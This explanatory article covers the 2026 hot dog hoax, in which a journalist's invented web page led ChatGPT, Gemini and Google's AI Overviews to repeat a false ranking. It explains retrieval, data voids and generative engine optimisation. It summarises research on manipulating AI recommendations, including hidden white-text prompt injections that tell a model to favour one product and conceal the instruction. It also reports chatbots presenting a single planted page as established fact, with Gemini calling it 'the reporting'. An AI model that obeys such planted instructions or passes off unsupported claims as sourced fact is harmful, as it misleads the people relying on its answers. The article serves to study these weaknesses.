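# The 2026 hot dog hoax: how a journalist got ChatGPT and Google's AI to repeat a false claim

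## How AI systems answer questions from the web

The 2026 hot dog hoax was a test of AI systems that search the web. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, posted an invented article on his personal website, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were naming him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Germain had no access to either company's software. The false claim got into the answers the same way other information from web pages does, and that process explains most of what is odd about the episode.

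### Stored knowledge and fetched pages

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini use large language models, which learn to produce text by training on a huge amount of it. A model can reproduce much of what was in that text, such as the capital of Peru or the plot of *Hamlet*, without looking anything up. But training stops at some date, and the model contains nothing published later.

An AI system that uses retrieval fetches web pages when someone asks a question and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Retrieval doesn't change the model, so the fetched text affects the next person's answer only if the system fetches the same page again. The hoax worked quickly because a page can enter an answer as soon as a search engine has indexed it, without anyone training a new model.

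Both sources can feed one answer, and the reader usually can't tell which part came from which. In *What Drives AI Citations*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected daily answers to 651 questions about American home internet for 90 days, then reran the questions in a way that exposed the searches behind the answers. ChatGPT's own search had retrieved every page it cited, but no page supported 46% of its brand mentions. An answer can therefore link to a page as a source (a citation) without naming a brand as a good choice (a recommendation), or recommend a brand without citing a page.

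Their second set of questions concerned small sellers of business software, about which the models had stored very little. There a company kept a stable place in the answers only when the search found evidence about it. (Both sets used small models through a developer interface, so the percentages may differ in the consumer apps.)

### From question to answer

Google's developer documentation illustrates the process with the question "Who won the euro 2024?" The model first determines whether a search would improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs its own query, in this case "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". ChatGPT may search when a question would benefit from current information or when the user turns search on manually, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search is more likely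 for obscure subjects, because the training text probably had nothing about them.

AI systems often turn one question into several search queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", process the results and then search for "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google calls sending several related queries at once "query fan-out". In its guide for website owners, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Chen and Koudas found that the systems write new queries for every answer, even to the same question, so outsiders cannot list in advance the searches a page would have to rank well in.

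Next comes ranking. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built a working model of the whole sequence over 171,003 web documents. A retriever R picks the k best candidates for a query q from the whole collection D, a reranker F sorts them again with more care, and a generator G, the language model, writes the answer A:

$$A = G(q, F(q, R_k(q, D)))$$

The reranker receives only the pages the retriever found, and the generator receives only those the reranker passes on, so a page dropped at either stage can't affect the answer, however persuasive its text.

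This model system scores passages rather than whole pages. Its retriever uses BM25, a long-established formula that gives higher scores to passages containing the query's words, especially rare ones. The reranker then scores how well each passage, taken separately, fits the query. Neither step checks whether a claim is true. Commercial search engines add other signals, and Google says that its ranking favours high-quality content while other systems block spam. But a page that looks relevant and respectable can still rank highly when its claims are false.

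The model writes a single text from the surviving passages, and the system attaches links. In Google's football example, the answer has two sentences. A page from Al Jazeera supports the first, and a page from UEFA supports the second. Guerra and colleagues distinguish four possible outcomes for a search result: the answer can cite it (content and link), use it (content without a link), list it (link without content) or leave it out.

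Links give readers a limited way to check an answer. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. They split these AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims, compared each with the cited pages, and found that 11.0% lacked consistent support from those pages. The comparison did not test whether the pages were true, so an answer that accurately repeats an invented claim and links to its source counts as fully supported.

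### ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews

Users choose to open chatbots such as ChatGPT and the Gemini app, but an AI Overview appears in an ordinary Google search whenever Google's systems determine that one would help. Xu and colleagues cite a Google figure of more than 2 billion AI Overview users, many of whom may not realise that a machine wrote the text.

ChatGPT sometimes sends its queries to outside search companies, and OpenAI says only that the ranking of results depends on "multiple factors". A user's saved memories and approximate location can change the queries, so two people who ask the same question may get answers based on different pages. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search uses a median of three sources per answer, compared with nine or ten results on a page of Google.

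At least in the version that Google documents for developers, Gemini searches the web through Google Search. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* says that some of the app's responses come without links or a Sources button.

AI Overviews run on a customised Gemini model alongside Google's ranking systems (Google, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, 2025). Users can now ask a follow-up question from an overview to continue into AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search. Google announced this change in May 2026 in *A new era for AI Search*.

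How often an AI overview appears depends heavily on what people type. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports overviews for 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries in December 2025. Xu and colleagues found them for 13.7% of trending searches in spring 2026, about half of which were on sport. In that trending sample, the rate was 64.7% for searches worded as questions and 9.5% for the rest, and it was highest for searches of six words or more. Long, specific questions therefore get AI answers most often, and they are probably also the questions that the fewest pages address.

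Each product draws on its own set of pages. For the same query, Grossman and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.18 between Google's ordinary results and its AI Overview, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. With about nine pages in each list, that is two or three pages in common. AI Overviews and Gemini overlapped even less, at 0.11, although Google makes both. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains in overviews were absent from the first page of results, so a page can miss the first page and still end up in the answer. That doesn't fit well with Google's description of overviews as "backed up by top web results". Fan-out is a plausible reason, since the overview may collect pages for queries that the user never typed, but these measurements can't confirm it.

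### Ways to influence an answer

For decades, site owners have used search engine optimisation (SEO), which means shaping web pages so that search engines rank them higher, for instance through titles, descriptions and headings. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping pages so that AI answers use, cite or recommend them. GEO still depends on SEO, because a page usually has to appear in the search results before the model can use it. When Kim and colleagues tested methods that rewrite only the body text to suit the language model, the pages often ranked worse, and some dropped out of the results before reaching the model. Google tells site owners that many GEO "hacks" don't work on its search.

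A self-ranking list is a "best of" article in which the publisher puts itself or its product first. The format suits AI search because people ask for the best of something and the article uses nearly the same words. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a paragraph close in meaning to the questions received more citations than other pages on the same website. Popular GEO additions such as FAQ blocks made no significant difference.

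A planted page is one that somebody publishes so that AI systems will repeat a false or slanted claim in it. It can work almost at once, but it stops working when searches no longer find it. Training-data poisoning corrupts the text used to train a model. It has no effect until developers train a model on that text, but afterwards it works without a search. If developers train a later model on a planted page, the page becomes a form of poisoning and can keep working after searches no longer find it.

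Prompt injection is a different technique that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a line of invisible text telling it to recommend a certain shop. A planted page can consist entirely of ordinary, visible text that makes false claims, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would not detect it.

### Data voids

A planted page's chances of success depend a good deal on how many other pages compete with it. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and danah boyd, of Microsoft Research and the institute Data & Society, described searches with little competition in *Data Voids* (2018). They defined a data void as a search term for which relevant material is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. A search for "basketball" has a practically endless supply of pages, while a random string of letters has none. Many rare searches fall between these extremes,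 with so little material that a new page can take over the results.

Golebiewski and boyd's example was Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both listed tens of thousands of results, but the first page consisted mostly of pages that services generate automatically for every town in the country. Bing recorded so few searches for the name in February 2018 that the two suspected the searches were their own. The search engine thus lacked both good pages and a record of what earlier searchers had found useful. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone could get a website onto the first page fairly easily with some new content and a little SEO.

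A void can also appear suddenly. Few people searched for Sutherland Springs, another small place in Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. In the first hours after the attack, false posts linking it to the left-wing Antifa movement had little to compete with.

In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines of the time never told users when information was scarce, because their designers wanted them to return something. A careful reader could still notice the odd mix of blogs and fringe forums on a page with few good results. Guerra and colleagues argue that an AI answer removes this warning, because a fluent paragraph looks much the same whether it is based on many good sources or one bad one.

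### Two questions compared

In the football example, someone might publish a page claiming that England won Euro 2024. Spain won, and thousands of pages record this, published by newspapers, football associations and encyclopedias that had no need to copy one another. The search engine passes perhaps eight or ten pages to the model. To be among them, the false page has to outrank long-established sites that match the query just as well and have a far better record with readers and other websites. SEO can narrow that gap, but the false page most likely never reaches the model. If it does, it arrives with several pages that contradict it, so the model has the disagreement in its material as it writes.

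Guerra and colleagues give the example of a made-up children's supplement called Ulvexa. A parent hears of it in an online forum and asks whether it is safe, but the only page about it is one its promoter wrote. In a system like that of Kim and colleagues, every step favours the promoter. The retriever gives the most weight to rare words, so the invented name counts heavily. The reranker scores the passage by its fit with the question, and this one scores highly because the promoter wrote it to answer exactly that question. Since a ranking only puts candidates in order, the page comes first when it is the only one. The model then receives a relevant, top-ranked page and no other source to compare it with.

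More than one AI system may repeat a false claim from the same page. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared Google with four AI systems on 1,000 "top ten" style queries and found that the AI systems relied on a concentrated set of shared sources for niche subjects.

A system could refuse to answer when there is too little material. Google wrote in March 2025 that it had introduced improvements designed to limit AI Overviews on searches that fall into data voids. To do this, a system has to recognise the void, and the number of results is a poor guide, as the tens of thousands for Harrold-Oklaunion show. A void can also exist where two well-covered subjects overlap. The web has plenty of material on technology journalists and on competitive eating, but before Germain's page it had almost nothing on the two together.

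## Before the experiment: early errors and the trade in AI recommendations

An AI Overview went badly wrong in a data void in May 2024, within weeks of Google launching the feature to all US users. A user asked how many rocks to eat each day, and the overview replied that geologists recommend at least one small rock. The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* traced the advice, almost word for word, to a 2021 headline in the satirical newspaper The Onion. Many of the screenshots circulating at the time were fake, but Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the rock answer was real.

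### Glue and rocks

Google explained what happened in *AI Overviews*, a blog post published in the following days. Almost nobody had searched for the question before, and almost no pages treated it seriously. A geological software supplier had republished the Onion's joke on its website, so the best match for the question was on a geology site. The overview summarised that page and linked to it.

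Another overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. 404 Media traced the suggestion to an 11-year-old joke by a user of the discussion site Reddit. The web must have thousands of sensible pages about keeping cheese on pizza, so this was not a data void. The system still used the joke, which happened to address the exact problem.

Nobody wrote either joke to fool an AI system. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, attributed the errors to gullibility, which he considered a basic trait of all language models. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, compared them with an older prank. In 2005 a Google search for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush's official biography, because pranksters had linked to it with those words. Those searchers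 landed on a White House page and could see the joke for themselves, whereas the AI answer presented eating rocks as a plain recommendation.

Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on satire and forum posts. These were reasonable fixes for the errors of 2024, but none of the changes Google described would obviously stop a serious-looking false article on an ordinary website.

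### Rewriting pages for AI answers

By then, researchers had begun to measure how much a page's wording affects its place in an AI answer. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term generative engine optimisation in *GEO*. They wanted to help website owners, who stood to lose visitors as AI answers let people get information without opening their pages.

Their system took the top five Google results for a question and gave the text to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which wrote an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again. They ran the test on 1,000 of the 10,000 questions in their benchmark.

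An AI answer has no simple ranking, so they measured a page's visibility by how many of the answer's words cite it, with more weight for words near the top. For a page *c*, the score is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s| \, e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s \in S} |s|}$$

where *S* is the set of sentences in the answer, *S_c* the sentences that cite the page, |*s*| the number of words in a sentence and pos(*s*) its position. They scaled the scores so that the pages in an answer add up to 100%. With five pages, an even split would give each of them 20.

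| Change to the page | Average visibility |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 |
| More fluent wording | 24.7 |
| References to sources added | 24.6 |
| Technical terms added | 22.7 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 |
| Unusual words added | 20.5 |
| More of the question's keywords | 17.7 |

Quotations raised visibility by 41%. On a second measure, for which GPT-3.5 rated qualities such as a page's relevance and influence on the answer, the best gain was 28%. Stuffing a page with keywords, an old SEO trick, reduced visibility. Results were similar on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, where quotations raised the score on the first measure from 24.1 to 29.1.

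Changes that made a page appear to have evidence worked best. In one example, the rewriting model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into a page about robots and jobs, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. The visibility score depends on the number of words and their position, so an invented statistic can raise it as much as a real one.

Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When they added references to every page, the page that Google had ranked fifth became 115.1% more visible and the top page became 30.3% less visible. They saw this as good news for small businesses that can't compete with large companies in ordinary search, but anyone else with an obscure website would benefit equally.

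These tests, though, always gave the model the rewritten page, so they couldn't detect the loss of search ranking that Kim and colleagues observed. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) raises the related objection that several of the standard tests fix the set of competing pages in advance. Its alternative is to publish rewritten pages for 80 fictional brands and track how AI systems rank them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, concludes that commercial claims about GEO go beyond the evidence.

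### Attacks on recommendations

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), at ETH Zürich, studied the same influence as a security problem. Their paper, *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, defines a preference manipulation attack as text on a web page that gets a model to favour the attacker's product over competing ones. They put 50 pages for fictional cameras, books and news sites on their own domain and tested them on Perplexity and Microsoft's AI search, Bing Copilot.

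Most of the attacks used prompt injection. One camera page contained an instruction in tiny white text to mention only that camera and not reveal the instruction. Bing recommended both of two comparable cameras every time when there was no attack. When one seller used an attack, Bing recommended that seller's camera 2.5 times as often as the other, because the honest seller lost recommendations. The method also worked against famous brands. Hidden text raised the share of Bing's answers that recommended the fictional cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, compared with 57.9% for real cameras from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

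If manipulating AI recommendations is profitable, competitors will copy it. Nestaas and colleagues tested four competing products and varied how many of the sellers attacked. They found a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but when many attacked, all of them got fewer recommendations than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, which the group accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product when it encountered several attacks at once.

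An attacker could also put the instruction on a third party's page. On Bing, this worked at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successes the answer didn't mention that page, so a seller could plausibly deny involvement.

The milder attacks are more like the hot dog page, because it contained no hidden instructions. In some cases, greeting Bing by name and praising the product was enough. Repeating the user's words also helped. When the user asked for "the best camera", a line calling the product the best camera to buy made it the only one mentioned in 36% of answers, compared with at most 9% for other combinations.

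That makes it hard to say where an attack begins. A shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" is matching its text to what people search for, which SEO has always encouraged. To police such a claim, a search engine would have to find out whether it is true. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* proposes to draw the line by truthfulness, disclosure and the absence of hidden instructions. These are sensible ethical criteria, but a search engine applying them would still have to check whether the shop's claim is true.

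The Zürich experiments share a limitation with the GEO paper. The dummy pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so most of the test questions named the group's own domain. In one exception, the group hid an instruction in a footnote on its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which already ranked near the top of searches for the lab. When asked about the lab, Bing Copilot and Perplexity both called the GitHub page the most reliable source, and often didn't cite the lab's main website, the highest-ranked result. Nestaas and colleagues had warned the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building further protections.

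### The business of self-ranking lists

Marketers, meanwhile, had a format that did get through the search. In *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, the SEO consultant Lily Ray describes how companies fill their blogs with lists in which they rank themselves. Some agree to include one another ("you mention me, and I'll mention you"). Companies also put the current year in the title, because searches for the "best" of something favour recent pages and ChatGPT often adds the year to its own queries.

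Query fan-out also helped the format. *The Proof*, from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency that advised clients against such lists, describes a user who asked for a great agency at combining SEO with paid search advertising. ChatGPT broke this into searches such as "Top seo agency" and "Best ppc companies". An unusual question thus became common searches that agencies had already been writing for.

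The result can look like independent advice. When Ray searched for the best content marketing agencies, the AI Overview recommended several companies and cited articles in which those same companies had put themselves first. She places the practice in a "gray area" of SEO: legal, and not always against Google's rules, but misleading, because "best" implies that someone has tried the competitors. (She later found that several heavy users of the format had lost visibility in Google from January 2026.)

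The most quoted figure on these lists comes from Ahrefs, which sells SEO software. In *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, Allsopp (2025) collected ChatGPT's answers to 750 requests for recommendations of software, consumer products and agencies, and sorted the linked pages by type. "Best" lists in blog format made up 43.8% of the links.

Germain misdescribed the figure in an interview after the hoax, Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He said that in about 44% of cases ChatGPT cites a post on a company's own website in which the company names itself the best. Ahrefs's 43.8% is a share of links rather than answers, and it covers lists by any publisher, including review sites that rank other people's products. Every request in the study asked for a recommendation, so the figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT's answers in general.

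Allsopp counted companies' own lists separately. ChatGPT linked to a list on a recommended company's own site in 34% of the software answers, 17.2% of the agency answers and 4% of the product answers. These figures are slightly too high as a measure of companies ranking themselves first, since a few put themselves lower. One property software company ranked itself seventh. Even with this correction, the software figure is still striking and Germain's broader point holds.

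Ordinary search had much the same problem. Of 250 Google results pages for "best" software searches, 169 contained a list whose publisher had ranked itself first. AI systems that draw on such results will receive these lists, regardless of how the model uses them. Of the lists ChatGPT cited, 35% were on domains that few good sites link to.

It is less clear that the lists cause recommendations. Brands near the top of a cited list were more likely to appear in ChatGPT's answer, but a good or famous product would probably do well in both places. Allsopp nevertheless advised software companies and agencies to publish self-promotional lists, and saw no apparent downside. His colleague Makosiewicz later tested this directly and was more cautious in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (2026). AI systems were still citing such lists at the time of the hoax. Peec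 AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, which covers 232,000 citations from December 2025 to February 2026, found that the self-promotional share held steady.

### Kremlin-linked sites: flooding or data voids?

Companies publish self-ranking lists mostly to sell software. In 2025 a dispute began over whether Russian propagandists were doing something similar with news through the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at AI models than at human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

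In March, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, such as that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers. The theory is that the network publishes so much text that it gets into AI systems, through either training data or search. NewsGuard, quoted by Meduza (2025), stressed search and accused the network of infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. NewsGuard's follow-up, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), put the failure rate at 24% in May, but that figure also counts chatbots that gave no answer.

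In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and had grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW that even innocently worded questions had produced misinformation. That answers part of the complaint, but an innocently worded question can still be about a topic that only Pravda has covered.

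For their own test, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

The questions were chosen to distinguish between the two explanations. If flooding works, Pravda sites should turn up in answers to all sorts of questions about the war, but if data voids are to blame, only in answers to questions nobody else has written about. The mainstream press had thoroughly covered three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to these cited Pravda. All 34 citations were in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

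This is good evidence about citations, at least for Copilot, which produced 28 of the 34, but it explains the false answers less well. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 false answers must have some other source. Gemini gave the most false answers and never cited Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues concede that they can't rule out hallucination, where models make things up, though they think it unlikely because several chatbots got the same questions wrong. Citations also show only what a search fetched, not whether the same text had entered the training data.

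The two explanations are also less opposed than the dispute suggests. A data void can do harm only once someone fills it, and a network that republishes everything will fill many voids without targeting any. Lawfare describes roughly this process, in which disinformation exploits data voids by saturating fringe websites with a story until AI systems pick it up. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on niche topics, which Pravda does not. That argument concerns the network's intentions, which don't change the answer a chatbot gives its user. They do seem right that volume achieves little on subjects that reliable sources have covered well.

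### The leftover pizza update

If scarcity matters more than volume, a single page should be enough. Lily Ray had already seen something similar happen by accident. In 2025 she asked Perplexity for the latest SEO news, and its answer included a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". A core update is a broad change to Google's ranking, and this one never happened. Perplexity cited two agency blogs whose articles appeared to be AI-written. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray suspects that the false claim began in one AI-written article and that other automated sites copied it until it had enough sources to look established.

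In January 2026 she tried it on purpose. She had an AI write an article about another non-existent core update, saying Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza", and posted the article on her blog. Within 24 hours Google's AI Overviews reported an update that month, although hers was the only site to mention one. When she asked about the pizza, the overview repeated that detail and connected it with Google's real trouble over pizza questions in 2024.

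ChatGPT also repeated the story, but it noted that the announcement didn't match Google's formal communications. That claim could be checked because Google publishes its core updates, whereas an invented contest among journalists has no official record to contradict it.

Ray deleted the article after other websites began to copy it. She wondered whether her reputation had contributed to the result, since many sites link to her blog and she is a recognised authority on Google updates. A search engine might therefore have had fair reason to rely on her article. Germain, who had heard from her how widespread the manipulation was, repeated the test on a personal website that hardly anyone visited.

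## The February 2026 experiment

Ray had told Germain that one article, published anywhere on the internet, could change the answers people got from AI Overviews and ChatGPT. In a May 2026 radio interview, On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Germain said he had found this hard to believe of a tool like Google Search, so he had decided to test it.

He wanted a claim silly enough to draw attention to what he considered a serious problem. He told Scientific American that calling himself the best technology reporter might have been unethical, so he "went looking for something that was dumber".

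### The hot dog page

Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". "Every word is a lie," he admitted in his BBC report on the test, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). Without evidence, the article described competitive hot dog eating as a popular hobby among technology reporters and based its ranking on the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which doesn't exist.

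Germain ranked himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that this is a modest total by professional standards. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had given him permission. dev.ua's *BBC journalist hacks ChatGPT and Gemini in 20 minutes* names two of the real reporters, Drew Harwell of the Washington Post and Nicky Woolf, who hosts the BBC's *The Interface* podcast with Germain. Part of the list could pass a quick check, since anyone who looked up Harwell would have found a real technology reporter.

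Germain published the article on his personal website, which he described to On Point as "basically a business card". This was the main change from Ray's leftover pizza test, which she had run on her well-known blog.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking, sometimes with a note that it might be a joke. Germain then added an update, dated 5 February, insisting that the article was not satire, and for a while the answers seemed to treat it more seriously. He contacted Google before reporting his results, and noticed soon afterwards that its answer had changed. The BBC published his report on 18 February. When On Point's host asked how long the false answer had lasted, Germain replied "weeks". The dates make that plausible, at least for some users, but he was recalling it three months later.

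### Results by system

Germain asked the question several times to see how the answers changed, and got other people to ask it too. His report gives these results:

| System | Repeated the claim | Linked to his page |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini app | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |
| Claude | No | Not applicable |

Google's answers followed the wording of his page almost exactly, according to Gizmodo. The Gemini app gave no source. One Gemini answer attributed the ranking to "the reporting" on the championship, which makes a post on a personal website sound like press coverage. ChatGPT and AI Overviews linked to the page but rarely mentioned that it was the only source online. To find that out, a user would have had to open the link and then search for a second source.

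Germain wrote that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, "wasn't fooled". Claude may have answered without searching, or its search may not have indexed the planted page yet. It could also have retrieved the page and treated it as a joke, which is the only one of these explanations that would show judgement. Gizmodo left open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower. Finding out would require knowing whether Claude searched and which pages the search returned.

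Some later reports list Claude among the chatbots that repeated the claim. The mistake probably started with the description of a BBC podcast episode, *Can you hack ChatGPT?* (2026), released the day after Germain's article. The description first asks whether listeners trust chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok. It then says that the programme put fictitious information online to see whether "the AI chat bots" would show any caution, and that they did not. Podcasting Today's *BBC Studios new tech podcast series The Interface makes No.1 in UK* combined the two passages and reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had all presented the championship as fact.

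Germain's own article is the better source, since he ran the test and singled out Claude as the exception. He doesn't mention Grok when he gives his results. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, correctly lists only ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews.

### The hula-hooping traffic police

Germain also published a made-up list of the best traffic police at hula-hooping. He invented the officers, assigned them to police departments and explained why each was famous. Chatbots were still generating praise for one of them, Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez, when he wrote his BBC article.

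This test got less attention than the hot dog test, but in some ways it is better evidence. Germain is a technology journalist, so a search engine might reasonably treat his website as a good source about himself and his colleagues. He has no such connection with traffic policing, and there was nothing else online about the officers to make the list look credible.

Kendra Pierre-Louis also reproduced the result while interviewing Germain for a Scientific American podcast released on 4 March. She typed "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" into Google, and the AI Overview drew on Germain's website to produce the claim that several officers had gained attention for using hula hoops in their routines. Its examples were Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly directed traffic with hoops and reduced accidents, and Rodriguez, now placed in Miami, who could supposedly keep three hoops spinning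 while managing traffic.

That was two weeks after Germain reported in a BBC article that the list was made up. The article was about hot dogs and had only a few sentences on the traffic police, so a search for hula-hooping officers could still lead to the invented list with no correction beside it. Pierre-Louis's search was about as easy as it could be, because she already knew about the hoax and used almost the same words as the page.

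### How the page reached the answers

The searches behind these answers aren't public, but the general process of retrieval explains the results well. If someone asks ChatGPT, "Who are the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs?", the model has no stored ranking, because nobody had published one when it was trained. A question about who is best also suggests a current list, which is another reason to run a search. Google Search already has results to work from, so the only remaining step is whether to show an AI Overview. Overviews appear most often for long, specific questions like this one.

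The system then writes one or more queries, perhaps "best tech journalists hot dog eating" and "hot dog eating contest journalists 2026". Germain's title contains most of the words in the first query, and the invented championship adds "contest" and the year for the second. The page therefore has a good chance of matching even if the system rewrites the question several times.

The next step differs a little from the example of the invented supplement Ulvexa, where a single rare word pointed to a single page. Here, "tech", "journalists", "eating" and "hot dogs" are all common. There must be a huge number of pages about professional eating contests and plenty that list good technology reporters, but each matches only half the query. A formula such as BM25 adds up the scores for each word, so a page that contains all of them ranks above one that contains half, other things being equal. A reranker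 would put Germain's page even more clearly ahead, since no other page answers the question.

Other signals, such as the number of links from respected sites, would normally lower the ranking of a website with few visitors. They can do so only if a better-linked page is also a reasonable match. Gizmodo found a flat line in Google's search-trend data for the topic, so there was also little record of earlier users choosing other results.

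Finally, the language model receives Germain's page, possibly together with pages about real eating contests or about journalism. None of these other pages contradicts him, because nobody had written an article saying that technology journalists do not hold a hot dog championship in South Dakota. If the model is more likely to accept a claim when no source contradicts it, it is more likely to repeat a false claim about an invented subject than one about a real subject.

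The page itself gave the model some grounds for doubt, since its answers occasionally warned of a joke. Germain then updated the page to state that it was serious. A human reader would probably find that suspicious, coming from the man ranked first, but the answers seemed to become less skeptical, which suggests that his assurance counted as evidence. However, Germain published no before-and-after counts, and answers to the same question vary.

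### Why this was not training-data poisoning

Several accounts of the hoax describe it as corrupting the data used to train models. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) introduced a long quotation from Germain by writing that "all it takes to poison AI training data is to create a website". Gizmodo correctly compared the method to an SEO trick, but also wrote that AI companies appear to scrape the web indiscriminately and feed the results into their models without vetting.

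The delay of less than a day makes this explanation very unlikely. To get a claim into a model through training, a company has to collect the page, include it in a training set, train the model and release it, which normally takes months. In a discussion on the forum Tildes titled *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took twenty minutes*, a reader made the same point and doubted Germain's report because of it. The reader noted that Google's documentation for Gemini 3 gave January 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff, about a year before the hot dog page existed.

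Other readers replied that the model didn't have to change overnight, because the system could search when someone asked. Germain had explained in his article that some AI tools search the internet for details they don't have, that experts consider them more susceptible when they do, and that his attack targeted this behavior. Landymore's *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, written for the technology site Futurism, described the mechanism the same way.

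The sceptical reader also objected that, about a year earlier, he had asked a chatbot to open several unique addresses on his own web server, and the server had recorded no visits. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because the chatbot may not have had web access switched on. A company such as Google also keeps copies of the pages it has visited, so it can use one without contacting the server again.

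Other evidence besides the timing also suggests that the claim came from web searches. ChatGPT and AI Overviews linked to Germain's page, which they could hardly have done so soon without a search. Their answers also seemed to change after he edited the page, and an edit can't affect what a model has already learned. Google's answer then changed within days of his contacting the company. The evidence is slightly weaker for the Gemini app, which showed no link, because it consists of the timing and the answer's resemblance to the others. Asking the same question with web search turned off would be a direct check, since the claim should disappear if it came from a search.

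Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, drew this distinction in a comment under the post. He described a similar experiment in which he tested the free chatbots on the search engine DuckDuckGo with something he had written. He concluded that text fetched during a search took precedence over what the models had learned in training, which gave the fetched text an unearned advantage.

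The mistake matters because the two problems need different remedies. Even with perfectly clean training data, a company's chatbot would still have repeated the hot dog ranking. Schneier's broader warning, that people will widely trust untrustworthy systems, holds for either mechanism.

Germain's page may well end up in the training data of later models. If it does, the data will probably also include dozens of news articles that call it a hoax. There would be no such articles about a planted page that nobody exposed.

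### What the test can support

The experiment is convincing evidence that one page was enough to get the chatbots to repeat the claim. A test like this usually needs a control, such as a similar question on which nobody has planted false information, to show that the answers wouldn't have appeared anyway. Here the specific details largely serve that purpose. A language model might invent a hot dog champion if asked, but it would be very unlikely to name Germain, a South Dakota championship and the others on his list by chance. The links in the answers also lead back to his page.

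It is much weaker evidence about how often the method works. Germain gave no count of how many times he and the others asked, or of how many answers repeated the claim, doubted it or left it out. Alyukov and colleagues, by comparison, published such counts for their test of the Pravda network's claims. Even a small count would have helped. If all *n* answers in a test repeat a claim, the lowest success rate *p* that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is given by

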